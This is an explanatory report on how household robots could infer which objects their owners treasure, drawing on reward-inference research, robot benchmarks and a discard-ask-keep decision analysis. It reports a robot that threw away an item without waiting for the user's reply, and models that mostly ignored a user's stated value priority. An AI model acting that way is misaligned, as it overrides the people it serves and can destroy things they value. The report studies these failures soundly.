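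The robot then searches for the weights θ that make the observed room most probable. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise p(s₀ | θ). To choose each adjustment, it works out what change would make each possible past more probable, then averages these changes, counting a past more heavily the better it fits the room and the current guess. In the vase example, a larger penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more probable, so this search alone would raise the penalty without limit. Shah and colleagues prevented this with a prior, a starting assumption that makes extreme weights improbable.

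Finally, the robot combines what it has inferred with the task it was given:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

The weights θ_spec come from the stated task, and λ sets how much the task counts. These weights tend to conflict with Alice's inferred weights, which usually favour leaving the room as it is because her own actions produced it, while the task usually requires a change. If an agent used this formula on the kitchen shelf, it could throw away both mugs if λ were large, or leave the shelf uncleared if λ were small. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for their experiments, but they suggested that a robot could instead ask Alice about the conflict.

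### Five small worlds

They tested the method in five simulated worlds, each a small grid of squares.

| World | What the robot found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | An intact vase in Alice's way | Walked round it |
| Toy train | A working train on a track, and an intact vase | Avoided both and let the train run |
| Apple trees | Two apples in a basket that started empty | Picked apples, though nobody had given it a task |
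| Batteries | A running train and one battery, where there had been two | Put the last battery in the train when it was needed |
| Far-away vase | An intact vase that Alice had no reason to go near | Broke it |

Alice's shortest route went nowhere near the far-away vase, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked straight through the vase, breaking it. Robots that simply penalised change spared this vase, but they didn't pick the apples, and they let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention it.

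In these runs, the robot knew where Alice had started. It did better when Shah and colleagues withheld this and had it treat every starting point as equally likely. It then spared the far-away vase, because from some of those starting points Alice would have had to go out of her way to avoid the vase. It also stopped wrongly inferring a preference for carpets, which it had done because most routes to Alice's door crossed one.

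The robot also became more confident that Alice wanted the vase intact the longer it believed she had been in the room. With the apples, a longer past made it less confident that she wanted them, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. Time therefore strengthens the evidence that a person wants to keep something, provided they had chances to get rid of it.

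The battery world shows that one state can fit two explanations. A battery was gone and the train was running, so the robot concluded both that Alice wanted the train running and that she disliked batteries. The second conclusion was wrong but harmless, because it led to the same action as the first.

Shah and colleagues called some of their assumptions unrealistic, including the hand-written features and the robot's complete knowledge of how its world works. The grids were also small enough for a computer to account for every possible past. The experiments show that a room can contain usable evidence about its occupant's preferences, but not how much a real kitchen contains.

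### What researchers did with the idea

A real home has too many possible pasts to add up, so *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that samples them. To run events backwards, the program trains one neural network to infer the person's last action from a given state, and another to infer the state before that action. It goes back a few steps, then simulates forwards as if the person were acting on its current estimate of their reward function. If that estimate rewards breaking the vase, the vase breaks in the forward run but is intact in the backward run. The program adjusts the reward function's weights until the two runs match.

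Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. When the cheetah had to run forwards, the program scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, compared with 13,236 for a program trained on the true reward function. A much cruder program, designed only to stay close to the snapshot, scored 6,466 from one snapshot and was clearly better at running backwards. But it failed at balancing, which seems to require inferring how the body got into its position.

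These snapshots recorded each joint's speed as well as its position. A picture of a kitchen shelf has no similar information about movement, so a mug looks the same whether somebody put it there this morning or ten years ago.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people guess someone's goal from a single picture, such as which of three gems a figure in a grid is heading for. Its program traces possible paths backwards from the figure. It needed ten samples for each possible goal, whereas an earlier method needed over 300,000, and its guesses matched people's in three studies. The paper opens with the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". Readers infer a tragedy from it, but the words supply facts that a camera would miss. A household agent that found tiny, clean shoes in a cupboard couldn't tell whether they were kept in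 memory of a lost child or bought as a present for a friend's baby.

*Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) tests whether a model can infer, from one snapshot of a household scene, what the person probably did beforehand, such as taking off their shoes or getting a box out of a cabinet. These recent, ordinary actions explain how an object got to its place, but not why anyone kept it.

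Better sensors can recover a little more. Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Reversed Imaging*, recorded 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched or moved things, or spilled liquids. They called the past "structurally underdetermined" by an ordinary image, because many events could have produced it. Thermal and ultraviolet cameras narrowed the possibilities by picking up body heat and residues such as skin oil. But the recordings ended about three minutes after contact. A thermal camera might show which mug the owner had just put down, but not which one their father used to drink from.

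Research on tidying makes the most direct use of how people arrange their homes. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange 93 kinds of household objects in pantries, fridges, cabinets and similar places. Their best model combined each person's earlier arrangements with what was already on the shelves, and put 59% of the remaining objects where the person had put them. The model learned where objects go, but not what they mean to someone. The data describe each object by its category, so the two mugs would have the same description.

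Ramachandruni and Chernova also want future versions to ignore stray placements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge. That makes sense for tidying, but it could cause an agent to overlook a keepsake. Somebody may have left a lone mug between two rows of books by accident, or put it there because it is a keepsake they would never drink from. A program that discards outliers would treat both cases as noise.

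### An egg timer and three clear-outs

Shah and colleagues' reasoning also applies to a keepsake. Suppose an agent finds a plastic egg timer at the back of a kitchen drawer, and the timer no longer rings. The agent starts from the base rate in the invented home, a 5% chance that the owner values it. If nobody has ever sorted the drawer, the timer would still be there whether the owner loved it or had forgotten it, so its survival is no evidence and the chance stays at 5%.

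Now suppose the owner has cleared out the kitchen three times, and each time took everything out and decided what to keep. Say that an owner who was indifferent to the timer would keep it with probability 0.5 each time, and an attached owner with probability 0.99. The chances of its surviving all three clear-outs are

- indifferent owner: 0.5³ = 0.125
- attached owner: 0.99³ ≈ 0.97

An object is therefore about 7.8 times as likely to survive if its owner is attached to it. Its survival raises the probability of attachment from 5% to about 29%.

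The agent should still think the owner probably doesn't care about the timer, but it now has a much better reason to leave it alone. If there is a 5% chance that the owner values the timer, throwing it out makes sense unless losing a valued object is more than 19 times as bad as storing an unwanted one. At 29%, that threshold drops to about two and a half times.

This result depends heavily on the 0.5, which the agent can't observe because it sees only what the owner kept, not what was thrown away. If the drawers are also full of dried-up pens and flat batteries, the owner evidently keeps almost everything, and 0.9 might be a better figure. Surviving three clear-outs would then raise the chance to only about 6.5%. Survival is most informative when the owner has no other reason to keep an object, so it also tells the agent less about useful things. If the timer worked, even an indifferent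 owner might keep it 95% of the time, and its survival would raise the chance to only 5.6%. The same applies to the two chipped mugs, which still hold coffee.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of evidence about preferences as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as a choice. Shoes lined up at an entrance are evidence because somebody could have left them in a heap. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who is wrong about the options may draw the wrong conclusion. People moving house usually have to choose whether each object goes in a box or the bin, unless they pay a removal firm to pack everything. An agent might therefore learn more about the timer from hearing how the owner last moved than from another hundred photographs of the drawer.

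### Things that stay because nobody looked

The owner in this example considered the timer at every clear-out, but real clear-outs are often more careless. Suppose the owner looks at the timer only one time in five and otherwise shuts the drawer. The timer then survives each clear-out with probability 0.9 if the owner is indifferent to it and 0.998 if they are attached. Three clear-outs raise the chance of attachment from 5% to only 6.7%. It would take about 20 careless clear-outs to provide as much evidence as three careful ones.

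Surviving clear-outs is weaker evidence of attachment when the owner may have forgotten where an object is. Suppose that half of the owner's things, loved and unloved alike, are in places where the owner never looks, and the agent doesn't know which places those are. Everything there survives every clear-out. However many clear-outs an object survives, the odds that the owner is attached to it can't quite double, so a 5% chance of attachment can't rise above 9.5%. Finding out which drawers the owner opens would help the agent more than counting further clear-outs.

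Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a related result about people who compare two options, such as two answers from an AI model. In this model, the log-odds that someone picks one option over the other are

ℓ = η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better the option is by the person's own careful judgement, β is how much attention they pay to the difference, and η is any default tendency to pick it. A large difference that people barely notice can produce the same choices as a small one that they examine closely. If attention halves, an observer needs about four times as many choices to tell which option is better. When attention and defaults are unknown, no method of analysis can in general separate them from preferences using the recorded choices alone.

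Xing studied comparisons, so the result applies to clear-outs only by analogy, though the analogy is quite close. Keeping and discarding are also two options, and keeping is the default because it is what happens when people do nothing. Xing also found that, in an experiment on perception, people's response times contained information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Likewise, an agent that sees an owner hold the timer over the bin for ten seconds before dropping it in can learn more about the owner's preference than it could from the empty drawer.

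### Being busy, putting things off and changing one's mind

The state of a home also reflects what people had time for. Lindner and colleagues imagine someone called Bob whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot couldn't work out from the mess how clean Bob would like the room to be.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to account for human failings when inferring preferences. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that treats mistakes as random noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program also allows for temptation, which makes a treat hard to resist once it is close, and it gave a 59% probability that the person really preferred the café. People who saw similar examples also explained them by temptation.

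The model behind this program has also been used to explain procrastination, so the same approach might work for lofts. An agent that knew about procrastination wouldn't assume that the owner of the unsorted boxes of "junk" in the home tours wanted them. But Evans and colleagues found that a few actions often fit several explanations, including false beliefs. A person might keep a box because they wrongly think it contains their tax records. Watching the person in more varied situations can help distinguish these explanations. A procrastinator may plan a clear-out and repeatedly put it off, whereas someone who loves the boxes would never plan one.

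People may also not yet know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this by inferring a reward function from someone who is still discovering what they like through trial and error, but it assumes that there is one true reward function to discover. That assumption doesn't fit Mina, whose feelings about her mother-in-law's furniture seem to have changed after the older woman died.

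### Homes that several people arranged

Lindner and colleagues pointed out that many people usually shape a place at once, although their model assumes only one. Hurdley disliked a carved face but kept it because it came from her husband's brother. A program that assumed a single occupant would conclude that the occupant liked the carving and liked it facing the wall.

Things that belong to people who live elsewhere are just as misleading. Parents who store an adult child's boxes may keep them through every clear-out because the boxes aren't theirs to sort. The fact that the boxes are still there is then no evidence of what the child wants. An agent that looks at the loft once can't tell the parents' decisions from the child's, however detailed the picture is. It could distinguish some of them if it saw who put things there and who took them out.

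Before long, the arrangement of a home will partly reflect the agent's own work. Shah and colleagues' method uses the state of the home when the robot first encounters it, before the robot has changed anything. Suppose an agent moves the egg timer into a box of electrical waste in March. If it looks at the box in June and infers that nobody wants the timer, it has mistaken its own decision for the owner's. It can avoid this error by keeping a record of what it has moved.

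### Two mugs with the same history

Suppose the father's mug and the supermarket mug have always stood side by side, and their owner uses, washes and puts away the two equally often and in the same way. For every past in which the owner cherishes the mug on the left, there is an equally probable past in which they cherish the one on the right. The total probability is therefore the same for each mug, so the agent must treat both as equally likely to be the cherished one, even after another ten years of the same evidence.

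If an owner has replaced all their other crockery twice and kept the same two chipped mugs both times, thrift doesn't explain the choice very well. The agent may infer that at least one of the mugs matters to the owner, and it should protect both. It can't tell which matters until something distinguishes them, such as the owner washing one by hand or mentioning their father in connection with it.

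### A value that has no feature

An agent can't use even perfect evidence if its reward function can't represent what the evidence shows. A feature such as "number of mugs" counts every mug the same, so no weight on it could make the agent prefer the father's mug to the others.

Current research on tidying leaves out personal meaning. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes people's arrangements by four considerations: whether an item fits the space, whether people can reach it easily if they use it often, whether it is near related items, and whether it is where people would expect to find it. A planner that used these considerations produced arrangements close to the ones participants had made. But if an owner kept their father's mug on a bedroom windowsill, a program limited to these considerations could only interpret the windowsill as an inconvenient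 place for a mug.

An agent can't simply invent the missing feature from the state of the home. Lindner and colleagues explain that a program that constructs its own features from a single state might assign a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to every other. Such an agent would protect every keepsake in the house, but it would also leave dirty dishes unwashed, because washing them would change the state.

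An agent may be able to notice that it lacks a feature needed to explain what a person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup. A person pushes the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. A standard learning program would treat the push as evidence about some feature it does have. The paper's program also estimates how well any of its available reward functions can explain the push. If they all explain it badly, the program has low "situational confidence" and gives the push less influence on what it learns.

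Suppose a household agent has features for price, usefulness and tidiness, and its owner keeps a mug with no handle. None of these features explains why the owner keeps it, so the agent could conclude that it is missing a feature. The agent has much less evidence of this when a keepsake still works. Usefulness fully explains why someone would keep their father's mug if it holds coffee, or his stepladder if it is safe to climb. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does. Only much more human input can expose the missing feature, because each action might fit some reward function until there are enough actions that no single function fits them all.

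An agent that discovers it is missing a feature still doesn't know what the feature is, but words can help. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a robot on demonstrations labelled with instructions, and uses the instructions to work out which parts of the surroundings matter for the task. An owner who said "be careful with Dad's things" would direct the agent to a feature it might otherwise have ignored. The agent would still have to find out which things were Dad's. That is probably the bigger difficulty for an agent built on a vision-language model, since a designer could easily give it a feature for mementos.

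### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice mostly picks better actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation alone can justify such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer who knew what the person would do in every situation would still know only the resulting behaviour, p(R), which many combinations of p and R can produce.

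Three different explanations predict that an owner will keep their father's mug through every clear-out. The owner may want the mug and act sensibly, they may want to be rid of it but always do the opposite of what they want, or they may want nothing in particular and keep mugs out of habit.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not lead an agent to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The programs for the sensible owner and the perverse owner are about equally long, because the second only adds two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. The program for an owner who acts from habit is even shorter, because it contains no account of wants or biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account of one person's biases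 is, by contrast, very long. Their other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition.

They contrast this with two milder ambiguities. Doubling every weight in a reward function leaves the best action unchanged, so an agent doesn't need to know the scale. And if a rational person's behaviour in one setting fits several reward functions, an observer can tell the functions apart by watching the person in enough other settings. But watching the mug's owner in more settings doesn't reveal whether they love it or perversely keep what they hate.

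In practice, nobody accepts the perverse-owner explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Designers can build such assumptions into an agent, so the result matters less for bizarre explanations than for ordinary ones that lead to the same behaviour. People keep some presents because they love them and others because they would feel guilty about throwing them out. An agent that assumed people keep what they like would be wrong about Hurdley's frightening carving, and one that assumed they keep presents out of duty would be wrong about the bronze Belinda's daughters gave her.

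More pictures of the two mantelpieces wouldn't show the agent which assumption fits which owner. The agent could ask the owners, but it would also have to interpret their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

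## What have robots and vision-language models managed so far?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an observer who starts with no assumptions about people, whereas the language models that direct today's household agents start with many, because their training data include a great deal of writing about what people keep and throw away. Robots that use such models can identify an object's owner fairly well, and they can often act on what the owner has said about the object. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can recognise what an object means to its owner when the owner has said nothing about it.

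### A closer look at a Lego car

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined robot tidying a desk with an intricate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone rather than take it apart and put the bricks away. But if a bag hides part of the car from the robot's camera, the robot can't tell whether it is an advanced model or something a toddler built. Kwon and colleagues wanted robots to look more closely before acting.

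Their system starts with a list of the objects on the desk. A language model writes a question about each one, such as whether the car is made of Lego, and chooses the best of five angles for a close-up. The robot takes the photograph, and a vision-language model uses it to answer the question. After up to five rounds, the language model picks one of five ways to tidy the object.

The MessySurfaces dataset, collected to test the system, contains photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, most of them office desks. For each object, a language model suggested five possible states and an action to suit each. Five crowd workers then looked at the photographs and voted for the best option.

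The system was on average 12.9 percentage points more accurate than three simpler versions. It was 27.7 points ahead of a version that asked no questions and worked only from the list of objects. It was 6 points ahead of a version that asked questions but saw only the wide photograph, and 5 points ahead of one that asked plain factual questions, such as what colour a cup was. Neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant. MessySurfaces therefore provides good evidence that a robot should ask itself questions about a scene, but only weak evidence that close-ups help. In a further test with a real robot arm, the system scored 18 points higher than the version without close-ups, a gap of about two objects out of 11.

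Looking closely helps with the Lego car because the evidence of somebody's work is on the car itself, but it would not help with the father's mug. One of the five options in a MessySurfaces question about a cup is that the cup is chipped or cracked and the robot should dispose of it. A robot that photographed the father's mug from every angle would see the chip clearly and might well throw the mug away.

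Kwon and colleagues recognised this kind of limit. The crowd workers agreed with each other only 67% of the time, and even a person who could see every photograph often disagreed with the majority's choice. The researchers suspected that the right action sometimes depends on the owner's preferences. When they added information about preferences to eight questions that both the person and the system had got wrong, accuracy improved by an average of 86%. The language model's questions also became less useful with each round. The researchers thought there might be little left to ask about a simple object without handling it or talking to the people in the room.

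### Whose backpack is it?

A robot that spends long enough in one place can learn about objects by watching people use them. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that walks around an office and records the people and objects it sees. It tries to recognise those it has seen before, and notes where they were and what the people were doing. When somebody asks it to find a particular person's backpack, a language model searches these records. The model can conclude that one person owns an object, that several people share it, or that the owner is unknown. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and being near it counts as only weak evidence.

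The researchers first tested the language model with 79 questions about an invented day in an office, only five of them about ownership. The full system answered all five correctly in each of three runs. Without the records of people handling objects, it averaged 33%, or five correct answers out of fifteen. Three simpler programs answered none of the ownership questions correctly. One of them, a language model given the contents of the database as a single block of text, correctly answered 61% of the questions about who had done what with an object, so it evidently had some of the relevant records but did not turn them into correct answers about ownership.

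The next test used three hours of a sitcom, in which characters pass things around and change their clothes. The system answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers deliberately mixed up half of the identities in its records, so it depends heavily on identifying people correctly.

In a real office with ten people and 20 objects, the robot had to find one of two similar-looking backpacks that belonged to different people. It went to the right one in nine runs out of ten. It did equally well when somebody had moved one of the backpacks.

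This is the closest any of these systems has come to telling the two mugs apart, because the robot used each backpack's history as well as its looks. The robot's records begin only on the day it arrives, so it could learn that one person owns and drinks from both mugs, but not that their father used to drink from one.

A robot that infers ownership from use could also misjudge keepsakes. The woman who kept her aunt's brooch in a safety deposit box had never really worn it, so a robot would have little or no record of her handling it and would probably report its owner as unknown. That is a reasonable answer, but a designer who lets the robot clear away anything without a known owner could be making a serious mistake.

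The robot might also attach the records to the wrong object. It recognises portable objects mainly by tracking them and comparing their appearance, and the backpacks were similar but not identical. If a visitor swapped two identical mugs while the robot was in another room, it could then protect the wrong one.

The same kind of record could still help a robot recognise personal value. A robot that notices who drinks from a mug might also notice that its owner washes that mug by hand but puts another in the dishwasher. Huber and colleagues did not try to infer personal value. They also warned that storing long-term observations of people raises privacy concerns, which would presumably be greater in a home than in an office.

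### Remembering what the owner said

An owner can simply tell the agent that a mug was their father's, but the agent then has to remember it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests this with a simulated robot in 12 virtual homes. The robot does each task twice. The first time, the instruction contains everything it needs. For example, the user might ask for the cup on the kitchen table, describe it as a white mug with a fancy handle, and add that it is their coffee mug. The second time, the user asks only for the coffee mug, and the robot must remember which one that is.

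Some tasks involve objects with a history, such as a graduation gift from a grandmother or a vase from a trip. Other tasks depend on routines, such as how the user likes the table set for dinner. A few tasks require the robot to combine facts from two earlier conversations. The table shows how often four of the six language models completed the tasks.

| Model | Full instruction | One fact to remember | Two facts to remember |
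|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% |

When there was only one fact to remember, routines caused most of the failures. The models remembered single facts about objects nearly as well as they followed full instructions, but GPT-4o's success rate fell by 20.8 points when a task involved two such objects. All these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

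The test was easier than a real home in several ways. The robot received descriptions in words instead of camera images, and it never misidentified or dropped anything. The researchers made sure the five memories given to the model always included the relevant one. In some tasks they placed a similar object beside the target, but the two always looked different, like a red cup and a blue one. A description like "white mug with a fancy handle" would not distinguish two identical mugs. A robot would need to track the father's mug itself, as the office robot tracked the backpacks, and attach the owner's words to that record.

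A more important difference is that the user in the second round always refers to the object by its meaning, so the instruction points the robot to the right memory. The father's mug is at risk from an instruction like "clear the shelf", which doesn't mention him. The software finds memories by comparing the new instruction with old ones, and "clear the shelf" may not be similar enough to "bring me Dad's mug" to retrieve that memory. A robot could therefore pass this test and still throw the mug away. Designers could reduce this risk by having the robot search its memory for each object before discarding it.

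The researchers also noticed that models sometimes ignored a memory and relied on common sense. One user liked toys on a bench at playtime, but the robot put them on a table in the TV room. Common sense would also suggest throwing away a chipped mug, even if its owner treasures it. Giving the models more memories made the problem worse, especially for routines. The researchers got better results by storing personal facts separately from the robot's record of past tasks, in a profile that linked each user to particular objects and habits.

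### Rules about rubbish

Current systems mostly decide what counts as rubbish by following rules that people give them in advance. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a set of household tests in 50 simulated layouts based on a real home. In one test, a robot receives a user's preferences or some rules for classifying waste, and must touch the object that fits them. In another, it must move particular pieces of rubbish from a coffee table to the waste or recycling bin. The robot also receives information about the household's routines or where things are kept when a task depends on it.

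The best system scored 80% at choosing the right object from such information. It used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to plan and write code for the robot's movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 38.3% in the same setup, but 73.3% when it could also use a separate model trained to control the robot. Models that controlled the robot without a planner scored at most 25% and generally did little better than random guessing.

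These scores measure whether a robot can apply a rule to the objects in front of it. The robot never has to judge whether an object that fits the rule is an exception.

Robots did much worse when they had to find the work for themselves. In four longer scenarios, including tidying a room and preparing for guests, the best overall score was 15.4 out of 100. The planners often wrote sensible instructions, but the robots got stuck repeating movements that had failed. For now, a robot may be as likely to damage the father's mug by handling it clumsily as by misjudging its value. As robots get better at handling things, misjudgement will become the greater risk, because they will be able to carry out more of their wrong decisions.

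*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a robot that threw something away without a user's instruction. The system, Thea, connects a language model to a robot's cameras, wheels and arms. In one demonstration, it waited until nobody was at a desk that still had things on it. It then loaded a page of tidying rules and classified an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish. It left alone the laptop, the power bank charging it, and anything whose state was uncertain.

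The robot told the user by message that it would discard the bottle and leave everything else. Without waiting for a reply, it picked up the bottle, dropped it in a bin and sent a second message to confirm this.

This was probably a sensible decision, since few people want to keep an empty juice bottle and the user could have taken it out of the bin. But a single demonstration can't show how often the robot would throw away something that mattered. The rule about uncertain items might not protect a keepsake either, because the robot could be certain that an egg timer no longer rings without recognising why somebody had kept it.

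After the robot handles an object, Thea uses a separate model to judge from camera images whether the action succeeded. In the demonstration, this model confirmed that the robot's grippers were empty and that no bottle was lying outside the bin. It would also have judged the action successful if the robot had thrown away the father's mug by mistake.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between checks that the software enforces and advice that the language model may not follow. The software enforces a check that stops the robot from driving into obstacles, but the tidying rules are only advice. A designer who took wrongful disposal as seriously as a collision could add an enforced check before the robot drops anything into a bin, for example by blocking the action if the owner has ever said the object matters. The system can also ask the user a question and wait for the answer, which Wang and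 colleagues suggest doing before the robot touches something personal.

### A woman with a box of mementos

A robot that knows an object is a memento still has to decide how much that should matter. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how vision-language models make this kind of choice. It used 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's task and about seven possible actions that favour different values, such as safety, efficiency or privacy.

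In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make space for a shelving unit, sorting boxes and other items into bins for donation or disposal. When it returns with an empty bin, a woman has stopped to look through an open box of personal mementos. The text describes them as mementos, so the model doesn't have to recognise them. A real robot would see only a woman going slowly through a box of old things, which is a useful cue, but she might also be looking for a screwdriver.

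Han and colleagues tested ten models that roboticists use. Given a free choice, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines. Privacy, meaning the protection of sensitive information, ranked low for several. This matters because many keepsakes are private, such as the objects connected with sad events that people on the home tours kept out of their public rooms. A robot that read a box of letters to find out whether they were precious might avoid throwing them away, but their owner might hate that it had read them.

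The researchers then told each model which value to put first. When this matched the model's earlier choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, it did so only 13% to 25% of the time, while random guessing would have scored about 20%. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its first choice would have scored zero in these cases, so the instruction had some effect, but it did not reliably lead to the action the user wanted. Failing to understand the actions was only part of the problem, because even when a model correctly said which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction less than 30% of the time.

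If household agents behave like this, an owner can't rely on saying "keeping my mother's things matters more than finishing today", because an agent that leans towards finishing might carry on clearing. However, training seems to correct this failure fairly easily. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on some of the scenes, its success in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen.

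The results may not apply to the best current models. Most of the ten models tested had between two and eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and were small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The leading commercial models are probably much better at following instructions. The scenes were also artificial. Language models wrote both the situations and the reactions of the people in them, and the researchers used those reactions to label the value behind each action.

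### The test that is still missing

None of these studies tests whether a model can look at pictures of a home and pick out the objects with sentimental value, and no other published test seems to either. The existing tests would be hard to adapt because their answers did not come from the owners of real objects. Crowd workers chose the answers for MessySurfaces, and GPT-4o invented the grandmother's graduation gift. A model could match all of these answers and still be wrong about what a particular person treasures.

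For a proper test, researchers could show vision-language models the photographs from the survey of 100 homes proposed earlier and compare the models' answers with the residents' own ratings. The test should leave out objects that the owner would happily replace with an identical copy. Otherwise, a model could score well by protecting laptops and frying pans.

Accuracy would be a misleading score, because a model that labelled every object worthless would nearly always be right. A better score would be the number of valued objects that a model would let a robot discard. Suppose that in the invented home with 1,000 objects, a model protects 200, including 35 of the 50 valued ones. It would have found 70% of the valued objects, but the robot would still be free to discard the other 15.

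The photographs should include the insides of drawers, cupboards and boxes in the loft. Otherwise, a model that only protected whatever was on display would score too well. Researchers should report the results for hidden objects separately. They would also have to keep the photographs private, to protect the owners and to stop companies from training their models on the answers.

The hardest part of the test would use pairs of similar-looking objects from the same home, one valued and the other not. A model would have to pick the one the owner would mind losing. It could first see the two objects against a plain background, then in their usual places, then in a week of video, and finally with a sentence from the owner about where one of them came from. Comparing its scores at each stage would show how much it learned from the objects' surfaces, their placement, how people handled them and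 the owner's words. With about 200 pairs, researchers could probably distinguish a model that was right 60% of the time from one that was guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

Models should also give a probability for each answer, because some pairs will be impossible to tell apart. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. With two identical mugs on a plain background, a model that gives each a 50% chance of being the precious one scores 0.25. A model that always gives one mug a 90% chance, and is right half the time, averages 0.41.

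## When should the agent ask, and what should it ask?

Once an agent has estimated the probability that a mug has personal value, it has to decide whether to throw the mug away, leave it where it is or ask the owner. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and on how much the owner minds answering a question.

### Discard, ask or keep

In a simple version of the problem, four numbers decide the matter:

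- p is the probability that the owner values the object.
- L is the loss to the owner if the agent discards an object they value.
- b is the benefit of clearing away an object they don't value.
- c is the cost to the owner of answering a question.

Keeping the object changes nothing, so it scores 0. If the agent discards the object, it gains b with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. If it asks, and the owner always answers correctly, it clears the object only when the owner doesn't value it, but the owner pays c either way. The expected scores are

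- discard: (1 − p)b − pL
- ask: (1 − p)b − c
- keep: 0

Asking is better than discarding when pL > c, that is, when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the bother of asking. Asking is better than keeping when (1 − p)b > c, that is, when the expected benefit of clearing the object is greater than that bother. The agent should ask only if both conditions hold. The table shows three cases with L = 500 and b = 2.

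| Example | p | c | Discard | Ask | Keep | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old mug | 0.02 | 1 | −8.04 | 0.96 | 0 | Ask |
| The same mug, busy owner | 0.02 | 3 | −8.04 | −1.04 | 0 | Keep |
| An empty juice bottle | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0 | Discard |

The agent is 98% sure that the owner doesn't care about the mug, yet discarding it is by far the worst option. When the owner is busy, the burden of a question outweighs the benefit of a clear shelf, so the agent leaves the mug where it is. It can still ask in the evening, when c is back to 1. Discarding the juice bottle has an expected loss of only 0.05, which is too small to justify an interruption.

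With c = 1, the agent should discard objects whose p is below 0.2%, ask about those between 0.2% and 50%, and keep the rest. It doesn't ask above 50% because the owner would probably say no. If c rises above about 1.99, asking is never the best choice, so the agent should discard objects below about 0.4% and keep everything else.

These numbers are invented, and evidence on the size of L is limited. But the decision about the old mug depends much more on b and c than on L, because asking is better than discarding for any L above 50. If clearing the mug is worth no more to the owner than avoiding a question, the agent should leave it alone.

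### Owners who let the wrong thing go

Owners can also make mistakes. The grandfather in Chicago who said he wouldn't cry over a snapshot, having just cried over it, might have told an agent to throw it out. Let e be the probability that an owner wrongly releases an object they value. Asking then scores

(1 − p)b − peL − c

For the old mug, each percentage point of e lowers the score for asking by 0.1. If e is 5%, asking still scores 0.46 and is the best choice. Once e passes 9.6%, keeping the mug without asking scores higher.

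With a less suspicious object, an unreliable owner has the opposite effect on the agent's choice. Suppose p is 0.3%. Asking scores 0.99 if the owner never errs, and discarding without asking scores 0.49. But if the owner wrongly releases more than a third of the things they value, discarding without asking scores higher, because asking prevents too few losses to be worth the bother.

An owner may also keep something they don't care about, but the loss is then at most b. So a question that makes people stop and think can be worthwhile even if they keep a few things they don't need. For the old mug, lowering e from 5% to 1% is worth 0.4, so the owner could put nearly 50% more effort into answering and be no worse off.

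### The Off-Switch Game

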